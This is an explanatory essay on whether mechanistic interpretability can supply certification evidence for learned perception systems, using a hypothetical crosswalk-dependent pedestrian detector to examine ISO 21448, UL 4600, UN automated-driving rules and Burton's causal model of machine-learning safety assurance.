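# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Certify Learned Perception Systems?

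## What certifying a learned perception system involves, and what internal analysis is

A learned perception system uses a trained neural network to turn a machine's sensor data into a description of the machine's surroundings. Driverless cars and automatic emergency brakes depend on such systems, and engineers are testing them for landing aircraft. Certifying one means showing that its mistakes will not hurt people more often than society tolerates, to a standard that a regulator, an assessor or the manufacturer will endorse. Mechanistic interpretability (internal analysis, for short) is the attempt to work out which patterns a network computes and how they produce its output, and to check the answer by altering those patterns.

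Suppose an engineer trains a network to find pedestrians in camera images. Most of the people in the roadway in the training images are on crosswalks, so the network learns to use the painted stripes as part of the evidence for a person. The test images come from the same streets, and the detector scores well on them. Then somebody steps out between two parked cars, far from any crosswalk, and the detector misses them. The detector relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Crosswalks do make pedestrians more likely, so the stripes are a useful cue, but they have no bearing on whether something is a person.

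This detector is hypothetical, but researchers have measured similar faults in real ones. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of everyday photographs, pasted them onto other natural backgrounds and ran five object detectors on the results. Missed objects per image rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. The detector with the 227% rise still kept 89% of its baseline average precision, the summary score usually used to rank detectors. Average precision can therefore stay fairly high even when misses more than triple. The pasted images look odd, which might explain part of the effect, but the researchers found a similar pattern in unaltered photographs. The detectors did best when the object fit the scene moderately well, and worse when it fit very well or very poorly.

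Two more hints come from studies of street scenes. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) examined a detector trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving images, and concluded that it may have learned to associate vehicles with roads, and so performs poorly when the background changes. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) reports a failure closer to that of the crosswalk detector. Two people were waiting to cross a street that had no crosswalk, traffic light or sign, and the model gave a low score to their intention to cross, which the paper attributes to the missing infrastructure. The comparison is limited because this model predicted what people would do and did not have to find them.

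### Between the sensor and the planner

In a conventional self-driving car, the perception network takes in camera frames, often with radar or lidar returns, and outputs a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and confidence score. Other software links these lists from frame to frame into tracks with speeds and headings. A planner then decides when to steer and brake. Because the planner uses the list rather than the image, it can't account for a pedestrian missing from the list unless another sensor detects them. Some newer "end-to-end" designs use a single network to go from camera images to a planned path, so the description of the surroundings exists only as activity inside that network.

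Safety engineers developed their methods for software that programmers write, rather than software learned from data. They specify what the whole system must do, divide that into requirements for each component, write code to meet each requirement, and then test the components before testing the complete system. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, asks developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. A reviewer who finds a line of code that traces to no requirement can ask why it is there.

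Nobody can ask that of the pedestrian detector, because its specification amounts to a set of labelled images and an instruction to reduce a numerical measure of error. Its habit of raising the score near white stripes is spread across millions of numerical weights, so there is no line of code for a reviewer to find and delete. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that the accumulated safeguards for ordinary software generally do not fit technologies "that are not specification driven". It also judged that large networks are so hard to understand that inspecting their internals for errors and gaps in coverage is impossible. Researchers pursue internal analysis in the hope that such inspection will eventually become possible.

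Without such inspection, developers rely on test scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) observe that assurance of a neural network often consists only of evaluation on held-out data, although DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. The crosswalk detector would do well in such an evaluation.

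### Who certifies, and on what evidence

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no agency has to approve a design before sale. According to the law firm Sidley's March briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, and none yet covers automated driving systems. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July the administration was drafting requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

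A federal standard covers automatic braking for pedestrians and sets performance tests at speeds of up to 45 mph. In November 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). A car passes this kind of test if it brakes in time, regardless of how its network recognised the dummy.

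European countries use type approval, which means an authority must examine and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving. These require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and keep monitoring vehicles after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The package consists of a global technical regulation, which each participating country, including the United States, can choose whether to write into its own law, and a type-approval regulation, draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of that draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object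 within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

Aviation authorities examine the design more closely and expect evidence about how developers specified, built and verified the software. For large passenger aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance on "learning assurance" for systems that contain machine learning. The guidance calls for monitoring a network's input and output and, as Valentin and colleagues read it, the network's internal representation of the situation.

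A developer can also choose to be assessed against a published standard. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough. UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. Customers and insurers may give weight to a favourable assessment, but it is not legal permission.

These differences determine whether an internal analysis can be used in certification. A pass-or-fail braking test has no place for one, but the new UN rules do in principle. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

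### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides this main claim into smaller claims, gives reasons why they together support it, and backs them with evidence such as test results, design records and analyses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency brake.

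The stated environment of a driving system is called its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which it is designed to work. The UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the ODD by geography, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and expected traffic. A narrow ODD makes the top claim easier to defend because the argument has fewer conditions to cover. For example, the argument for a driverless shuttle that runs only in daylight on one campus doesn't have to cover motorways or driving at night.

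In outline, a safety case for the crosswalk detector might claim that the car is acceptably safe on city streets by day. That claim rests partly on a narrower one, that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. The argument for the narrower claim is that the test images represent the ODD, so a low miss rate on the images implies a low miss rate on the road. The evidence is the test score.

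A safety argument based on a test score can fail even when the score is accurate. If one in fifty pedestrians in the test set is away from a crosswalk, and a detector misses half of these and nobody else, its miss rate is 1% on the test set but 50% on a street without crosswalks. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude such streets would not help, because any useful ODD includes ordinary streets between junctions. The safety case also needs evidence about which cues the detector uses to recognize pedestrians.

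Not every analysis would qualify as that evidence. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk given for the car supplier Continental, Schwalbe (2023) asks that a method for obtaining evidence measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and be applied correctly. Internal analysis has to meet the same conditions, and the hardest to meet is that the method be known to work.

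### Looking inside the network

A neural network turns an image into an output through a long series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In the runway-finding network that Valentin and colleagues studied, the network divides the image into 256 small patches, and its last internal layer holds 384 numbers for each patch. These 384 numbers form a vector, or a point in a space of 384 dimensions.

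Reading such a vector number by number, as if the 17th neuron stood for stripes and the 18th for legs, mostly fails because individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features share neurons. A feature here is a pattern that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations.

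A toy case shows how sharing can work. Take two neurons and three features, and give the features three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron now takes part in all three features, so it can't be named after just one of them. The features can still be read, however. When only d₁ is active, the activation vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Discarding the negative values leaves only the correct feature. When d₁ and d₂ are active together, each reads ½ instead of 1. Sharing neurons therefore distorts the readings little as long as few features are active at once. This seems a fair assumption for images, because any one patch of a street contains very few of the things a street can contain.

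Researchers use the same assumption to recover the directions from a real network. They collect activation vectors z from many images and look for a sparse dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are candidate directions, such that

z ≈ Dx = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ, with x mostly zero.

Each column d is an atom, and each number x is that atom's strength in the vector z. The dictionary has more atoms than z has dimensions (512 against 384 in the runway network), so many mixtures would reproduce z. The mixture is therefore chosen to be sparse, meaning that it uses only a few atoms. Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD, an algorithm that minimises the total squared error between the real vectors and their reconstructions while allowing each vector only a fixed number of nonzero strengths. A sparse autoencoder serves the same purpose, but it is a small neural network that learns to compress activations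 into a few active atoms and rebuild them.

The algorithm doesn't name the directions it returns. An analyst has to look at the images that activate an atom most strongly, guess what it represents, and test the guess. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) tested features on pairs of images that were identical except for an edit, such as a different traffic light state or the presence of a stop sign, and found that certain features responded to the edit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure as three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description.

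A driving network has good reasons to represent crosswalks, so an atom that activates for them is not a problem in itself. The concern is whether the pedestrian score depends on that atom. The path from features to an output is a circuit, which is the subset of the network's components, and the connections among them, that together carry out a particular computation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) maps circuits from a driving model's features to the separate scores it gives to possible driving paths.

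To confirm such a link, analysts ablate the feature, which means switching it off or averaging it out and watching the output. If atom j stands for crosswalks, they replace z with

z′ = z − xⱼdⱼ

and let the rest of the network run on z′. Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including whatever the dictionary failed to capture. To average the feature out, they set its strength to its mean over many images instead of zero, which keeps the activations nearer to what the network normally meets. If the score for a plainly visible pedestrian collapses after the ablation, the detector was using the crosswalk feature to find that pedestrian. A score that does not move is weaker evidence, because a second feature may carry the same information. Researchers also disagree about how real and how stable the atoms are in the first place.

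### Methods that resemble it

A saliency map colours the pixels of one image by how strongly the output depends on them. For the crosswalk detector, it might well highlight the stripes, and an attentive engineer would suspect that the detector relies on them. But each map covers only one image and doesn't show how the network processed those pixels to produce its output. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps hardly change when the network's parameters do.

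A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a concept they have chosen, such as "crosswalk present". If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. This is why Sharkey and colleagues describe probes as detecting correlations, not causes. Probes are also limited to concepts that researchers think to test for.

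Systems that include a language model can explain their predictions in prose, but an explanation is another output and may not describe the computation behind the prediction. In *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel* (2023), such a model was asked whether a pedestrian meant to cross and answered that nothing indicated so, "like a pedestrian crossing". The answer suggests that the prediction depended on whether there was a crosswalk, but only an intervention on the image or inside the network could show whether it did.

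### Three jobs for internal analysis

The most ambitious use of internal analysis is to find unknown hazards before release. An analyst with no suspicion of crosswalks would go through the dictionary, notice that a street-marking feature feeds the pedestrian score, and realise that the system might miss pedestrians on streets without markings. Once somebody suspects the stripes, they can test the suspicion by erasing the stripes from a few thousand test images with an image editor and counting the misses. Most of the value of internal analysis therefore lies in prompting the suspicion, which is hard to get otherwise. Barez and colleagues accordingly think methods that discover features may serve better against unknown failures than methods that need a list of concepts in advance.

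A more modest use of internal analysis is to support a claim that the safety case already makes, for instance that the detector finds people by their shape and movement. The analyst knows what to look for and can ablate the features for shape and movement as well as those for other cues. A positive result would strengthen the inference from performance on test images to performance on the road, because a detector that relies on shape and movement should depend less on which streets the test set contained.

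After release, the remaining job is to check whether outputs should be trusted as the system runs. The component that does this is called a runtime monitor, and it can use features as well as inputs and outputs. Valentin and colleagues built one for their runway network that flags an image when too few of the features relevant to the task appear in it. A monitor for the pedestrian detector would be harder to build, because an empty street and a street with a pedestrian the detector missed may produce much the same features.

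## How SOTIF and UL 4600 treat unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and UL 4600 both hold developers responsible for dangerous situations that nobody on the project has thought of. ISO 21448 describes a process for finding and reducing hazards during development and after release. UL 4600 lists what a finished safety case has to cover and leaves the process to the developer. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), SOTIF is original in dealing explicitly with scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

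ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) replaced a provisional version from 2019. It extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. It is still the current edition in December 2026. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026. The successor is unlikely to arrive soon, since the 2022 edition took seventeen months to reach publication even after national standards bodies had a draft to vote on.

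### From triggering condition to harm

An earlier standard for carmakers, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a hardware failure or a software bug. It assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from that function (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. For example, a network that runs exactly as trained, with input from a working camera, may still miss a pedestrian. The standard's introduction lists "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" among the causes of hazards, and adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

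A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability", such as a sensor with too short a range. The crosswalk detector arguably has both, because its developers specified it by example and included too few examples of people away from crosswalks.

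An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction". In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and its surroundings led to the mistake.

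For the crosswalk detector, the insufficiency is the network's reliance on painted stripes, and the triggering condition is a street without them. Together they produce what ISO calls an output insufficiency, here a pedestrian missing from the list of objects. The planner works from that list, so it keeps the car at speed, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Harm follows if the pedestrian is in the car's path and neither the pedestrian nor the driver (if there is one) prevents the collision.

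The rest of the car determines whether the network's insufficiency can cause the hazardous behaviour by itself. In a camera-only design, the insufficiency leads directly to that behaviour, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If a lidar would normally detect the person the network missed, the behaviour occurs only when the lidar's processing also has an insufficiency. ISO then calls the network's insufficiency a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

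Under these definitions, a weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. Until somebody has established that, ISO allows the term "potential functional insufficiency". If an analyst found that a stripe feature raised the pedestrian score, that would be a potential functional insufficiency. To show that it was an actual one, the analyst would need evidence that the car behaves dangerously where the stripes are missing.

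Engineers can also list triggering conditions more easily when the trigger is something present in the scene, such as fog, low sun or a billboard with a person on it. Here the trigger is the absence of crosswalk markings, and the scene looks ordinary because most streets have no crosswalk along most of their length.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them, which gives four areas. For the crosswalk detector, they might contain the following:

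| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person on a crosswalk in daylight, whom the detector reliably finds | A person in front of a low sun, whom the engineers have measured the detector missing |
| **Unknown** | A person in a carnival costume on a crosswalk, whom the detector would find although nobody has tried it | A person crossing where there are no stripes |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. In the 2019 version, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes it, hazard identification turns an unknown hazard into a known one, and hazard mitigation then turns that into a known safe state.

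Developers can reduce the danger from hazards before identifying them, for example by lowering the vehicle's speed or adding a sensor. But they can't tell how much such a measure has helped without some estimate of how often the unknown hazards occur.

The sorting also applies to only one version of a system. Retraining a network to handle low sun can make it worse at something else, so a scenario that was safe for the old version may become hazardous for the new one without anyone noticing.

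### The crosswalk detector in the SOTIF process

Borg and colleagues give a simplified outline of the process. Developers specify the function and analyse its risk. If the risk is not acceptable, they look for triggering conditions and judge whether the system responds acceptably. If it does, they move on to verification and validation; otherwise, they modify the function and repeat the process.

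Suppose the crosswalk detector's developers work through the clauses of the 2022 edition. Under clause 5 they specify a car that brakes for people in the roadway on city streets by day. Under clause 6 they identify the hazard, a failure to brake for a pedestrian, and set a criterion for how much risk may remain. Under clause 7 they list potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They include rain, low sun, dark clothing and people half hidden by parked cars, but not missing crosswalk stripes.

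Developers plan their tests under clause 9 of ISO 21448 and then evaluate the known scenarios under clause 10. In the 2022 edition, the headings of clause 10 list verification of sensing, planning and actuation, then verification of the integrated system, and finally an evaluation of the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. For example, a test on a track with no road markings might show that the car fails to brake in about half of the runs when a dummy steps out between two parked cars.

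The test has exposed a real hazard, but the engineers wrongly attribute the failure to the parked cars hiding the dummy's legs. Clause 8's measures include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing authority back to a driver. The engineers retrain the network with extra images of half-hidden pedestrians, and the car passes. However, the network may have learned only to recognise people emerging between cars, and may still depend on stripes to find somebody crossing an open street.

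Clause 11 of SOTIF covers unknown scenarios in about two pages. It requires validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk from them. Developers would typically drive or simulate many situations that they had not chosen for any particular danger, and record a failure each time the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The scenario becomes known only if somebody works out what the failures have in common. If one happened at dusk, another involved a child and a third involved a person with an umbrella, the missing stripes are not the obvious common factor.

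Under clause 12, the developers evaluate whether they have achieved SOTIF and make a recommendation on release. Clause 13, which is new in the 2022 edition, covers operation. Its headings include topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving issues, and the introduction gives field monitoring of SOTIF incidents as an example. The developers' last chance to learn of the crosswalk detector's flaw is during operation, and the first report may be of a collision.

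The annexes suggest ways to find what a team has overlooked. They are "informative", ISO's term for material that gives guidance but sets no requirements. The section headings in the draft for vote, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), include constructing scenarios from lists of factors, adapting conventional safety analyses to look for triggering conditions, validating perception systems, and sampling values for a scenario's parameters.

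Another annex section covers System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators, human operators and environment, identify unsafe control actions, derive constraints to prevent them, and work out how each unsafe action could occur (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*).

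Analysts applying STPA to the crosswalk detector would quickly identify the unsafe action "the planner does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path" and the cause "the detector left the pedestrian off the list". But a control diagram usually shows the network as a single box, so to explain why the detector would omit the pedestrian, they have to rely on what they already know or suspect about the network.

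### Residual risk and release

Developers decide whether to release a system by comparing its residual risk with an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". ISO's example is "one accident per X km", derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that, if met in testing, supports the claim that the system meets the criterion. ISO's example of a target is no hazardous behaviour during "a Y hour endurance run".

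The original uses X and Y as placeholders, which developers have to fill in. ISO's definition of unreasonable risk is little help, since it refers to what is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, list four principles that developers can use to justify a criterion under the standard:

- The new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
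- Its safety benefits should outweigh any new risks that it introduces.
- The risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system should add very little to the rate at which people die anyway (a principle known as minimal endogenous mortality).

The choice of principle can matter a great deal for a flaw like the crosswalk detector's. A car that hits fewer people overall, but more of those who cross away from crosswalks, might pass a comparison of totals. It would be less likely to satisfy the third principle, because adding training images of such people costs little.

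Abbaspour and colleagues also analyze an example feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception system judges whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, the feature may switch on where the driver needs to steer. The functional-safety analysis required no special measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis gave the hazard the same ratings for severity and controllability, but under ISO 21448 those ratings were high enough to require an assessment of the residual risk.

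The team traced one possible cause to a "latent learning problem" in the network. They then assumed, for the example, that the residual risk was too high, and added a requirement that the car use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its operational design domain (ODD). The example shows how a developer can comply by building a safeguard around a network without knowing what the network had learned wrongly. It doesn't show that the safeguard would be good enough, because the team assumed the level of risk instead of measuring it.

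A safeguard of this kind needs a second source of information that fails on different occasions from the first. For hazards nobody has identified, developers can only estimate from overall failure rates whether they have such a source, and measuring the rate of rare failures requires very long driving distances.

### UL 4600: a safety case with prompts

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL, an American standards body, first issued it in April 2020 and revised it in 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added self-driving trucks. The standards catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still lists that edition as the most recent.

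UL 4600 is goal-based. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a claim-based safety case and sets criteria for assessing it, but it doesn't define a development process or, for most documents, require a particular method of producing them. In a presentation on the first edition, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) pair claims with the question "What does safe mean?", arguments with "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence with "Where's the data?"

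UL 4600 guards against omissions with long lists of prompts, which are topics the safety case has to address, such as a type of sensor fault or an unusual road user. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that UL grades the prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and that developers have more freedom to depart from prompts with lower grades.

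UL (2023) requires developers to consider all the prompts on the lists and argue that risk is acceptable "despite these factors", but the vehicle doesn't have to cope with every one. Developers can often make this argument by excluding a condition from the ODD, but then they have to argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle not meant to drive in snow. Its safety case still has to cover unforecast snow, perhaps by arguing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough.

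The same rule would stop the crosswalk detector's developers from excluding people who cross away from crosswalks, because a car that can stop when it detects snow still can't stop for a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

The scope of UL 4600 lists the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data, as a topic for the safety case. The training images in the crosswalk example are biased, so a developer who followed the standard would have to discuss how well they represent the streets where the car will drive. A careful developer might notice that the images show too few people away from crosswalks, but would not learn from this whether the network relies on the stripes, because networks trained on the same images can learn different things.

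The scope of UL 4600 has no equivalent of ISO's four areas, and the standard treats unknowns mainly by stating that its own lists are non-exhaustive. UL expects design teams to add to them and describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The examples seem chosen to help readers imagine unusual situations, such as a field with cows and hay bales that serves as overflow parking, or a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire, among hoses and burning debris.

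### Safety performance indicators and assessment

After release, developers detect surprises with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds. According to Fratrik and Nneji, the indicators show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. When an indicator raises an alert, the developer has to find and fix the root cause, which may be in the testing, the procedures or the training data. The developer also uses the field data to improve the vehicle's design, the safety case and the risk evaluation.

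For the crosswalk detector, a useful indicator would be the share of pedestrians whom the lidar detects well before the camera network does. The safety case depends on the assumption that the network detects people early, and a rise in this share would count against that assumption even if no car had hit anyone. The developers would not need to have thought of crosswalks beforehand, but they would need a lidar, because in a camera-only car a missed pedestrian leaves no record unless somebody brakes hard or gets hurt.

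The standard also provides for assessment by both the developer and an independent assessor. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the assessment requirements and renamed the developer's part from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". An assessor judges whether the safety case conforms to the standard, meaning it is acceptably well formed and complete.

Conforming to UL 4600 doesn't imply any particular accident rate. UL treats the level of risk that is "actually acceptable to society" as a legal and policy issue outside the standard's scope. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, told Mobility Engineering that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of loss, not zero. As under ISO 21448, the developer has to propose that rate and defend it.

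The standards thus accept somewhat different evidence about unknowns. ISO 21448 relies mainly on an evaluation of residual risk backed by validation results, which usually means counting failures over a large sample of driving. UL 4600 accepts any argument that an assessor finds adequate, including one that relies on conformity with ISO 21448, and adds indicators that can later prove the argument wrong. An argument from field indicators is weaker before release because the field data don't exist yet.

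### Unknown to the engineers or foreign to the model

"Unknown" in both standards means unknown to the people developing the system. ISO notes that developers may or may not know of a performance insufficiency at a given stage of a system's life. The insufficiency may stay the same from one stage to the next while the developers' knowledge of it changes. UL's prompts are likewise meant to make developers consider what they may have missed, which Fratrik and Nneji sum up in the tag "#DidYouThinkofThat?"

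A learned perception system adds a complication, because a scenario that every engineer on the project knows can still fall outside what the model has learned. For example, the engineers would readily list people stepping out between parked cars as a hazard, but they might not know that their network treats a person there differently from a person on a crosswalk.

Some writers define "unknown" more by the model's training data than by what engineers have foreseen. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples from outside the training distribution as an example of what SOTIF calls unknown and unsafe. This definition is convenient because software can measure how far an image lies from the training data, but no tool can measure how far it lies from what engineers have imagined. However, a scenario can be unknown in one sense and not the other.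 Engineers may foresee snow and know that their training data contain none. Conversely, they may never have imagined two people carrying a sofa across the road, yet the detector may find them easily by their legs.

The crosswalk flaw fits neither sense very well. One in fifty pedestrians in the test images was away from a crosswalk, so if the training images were similar, such pedestrians are rare in the training data but not absent. A street without stripes looks like thousands of other training images, so a monitor that checks for unusual inputs might not flag it. The scenario is dangerous because of how the network uses the image, and engineers can't determine that from their list of scenarios or from the distribution of the training images.

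Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that thorough testing of known scenarios would catch this. Suppose the test team varies whether a crosswalk is present, and half of the runs have none. The detector misses half of the pedestrians in those runs, or a quarter overall. Its chance of completing 20 independent runs without a miss is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If the team then compares runs with and without stripes, the cause becomes obvious.

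The reply works whenever the relevant factor is on the list, and a good team might well include something as ordinary as road markings. It works less well for a cue that no human would think relevant, such as the texture of a kerb or a slight blur that one camera model produces, because teams choose factors that they expect to affect how visible a person is, and a network may respond to others. If internal analysis can help here, it is by adding factors to the list, which the standards' existing methods could then address.

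### Burton's causal model

ISO's cause-and-effect model begins with an insufficiency but doesn't require the developer to locate it in any particular part of a network. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the SOTIF approach to machine learning and places the insufficiency inside the trained model.

Burton's causal chain begins with causes such as limitations in the training data or in the model's architecture. These lead to insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiencies and produce an erroneous output. Later processing may catch the error, for instance by comparing the output with radar data. If it doesn't, the error can become a safety-related failure of the whole learned component. Burton takes the general scheme from an established model of computer dependability, in which faults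 lead to errors and errors to failures.

Burton states the safety requirement as a contract. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions about the operating environment, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the system's output M(i) for that input satisfies the safety guarantees. Ideally, for every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Nobody can prove this for all possible street scenes, so Burton replaces it with a probability. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i within the ODD, the system is acceptably safe when

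(sum of P(i) where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) where A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable share of inputs that the system handles properly. The difficulty is P, which nobody knows exactly for a real road. Developers therefore measure a failure rate on a sample and count each test input equally.

The crosswalk detector shows how misleading this substitution can be. It finds 99% of the pedestrians in the test set, which meets an acceptance criterion of 98%. But if 20% of the pedestrians the car meets on the road are away from a crosswalk, where the detector misses half, it finds only about 90% of all pedestrians and fails the criterion. The test team measured the miss rate correctly in each kind of place, but its test set had too small a share of pedestrians away from crosswalks.

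Burton concludes that measured failure rates will typically not be enough, and adds other kinds of evidence. Developers can evaluate insufficiencies of the model, such as a lack of robustness to small changes in the image. They can show that measures during operation catch a known share of the errors. They can justify design choices, including the selection of training data. Burton describes the step from this evidence to the system's actual performance as a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

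Burton includes internal analysis in the evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, as a group of "introspective measures". Burton warns that they "may not necessarily directly measure properties that could lead to errors", but says they may complement other analyses or increase confidence in them. Burton's example is a heat map that helps explain why the model failed on a particular input.

That criticism applies more to heat maps than to ablation. When an analyst switches off a stripe feature and half of the detections disappear, the experiment directly measures the feature's effect on the output. But Burton also asks developers to argue for a clear correlation between the property they investigate, how accurately their method measures it, and the safety-related failures that remain. Ablation on test images shows only that the detector uses the stripes. Developers still have to show how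 often this leads to a missed pedestrian on the road.

Burton's worked example is a pedestrian detector, and one row of its table concerns the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gets the right answer from a spurious correlation. Burton lists the effect as a source of false positives, where the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there. The crosswalk detector could also report people on empty crosswalks, but its more dangerous mistake is the false negative, where it misses a person because the stripes are absent. Burton notes elsewhere in the paper that false negatives may be harder to catch in later processing, and that for some errors of this kind there may be no effective measure during operation.

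The paper offers a framework and reports no experiments, so it can't show that evidence about a model's internals reduces the number of failures. It does explain why one might want such evidence. Burton lists lack of explainability among the factors that limit both the analysis of causes and the measures meant to catch errors during operation.

### What the standards' wording allows

The introduction, scope and definitions of ISO 21448, which ISO publishes free of charge, neither require nor forbid developers to analyse a network's internals. The headings of the other clauses, also free, don't mention such analysis, but headings alone can't show what the detailed guidance recommends. The examples of performance insufficiencies are limits on computing, sensor range and actuation, and "misclassification by algorithm". All of these describe what a system does or can do, not how a network arrives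 at its output.

Machine learning is nevertheless within the standard's scope. A table in the 2022 edition assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to this standard, in a row that wasn't in ISO's 2021 draft. The draft did have an annex section, D.2, called "Implications for machine learning", and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the same section in the published standard.

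A stronger hint is that the bibliography includes Christoph Molnar's guide to explaining black-box models, a survey of visual interpretability for deep learning, and a paper on "unmasking Clever Hans predictors". These come just before works on communication between vehicles, the subject of section D.4. The bibliography seems to follow the order of citation, so ISO probably cites the three in the machine-learning section. The committee evidently knew of the problem that the crosswalk detector illustrates. But a developer can conform to the standard without following anything the annex suggests about interpretability, because the annex is only guidance.

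UL 4600 also leaves developers free to choose their methods. UL describes it as prescribing the topics that a safety case must address, and explicitly allows a "heterogeneous approach to arguments". Its published scope does not mention activations, features or explanations of a network's output. Under that text, a developer could offer an analysis of a network's internals as evidence, and an assessor could reject it as unproven. Other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800, give more specific guidance on machine learning.

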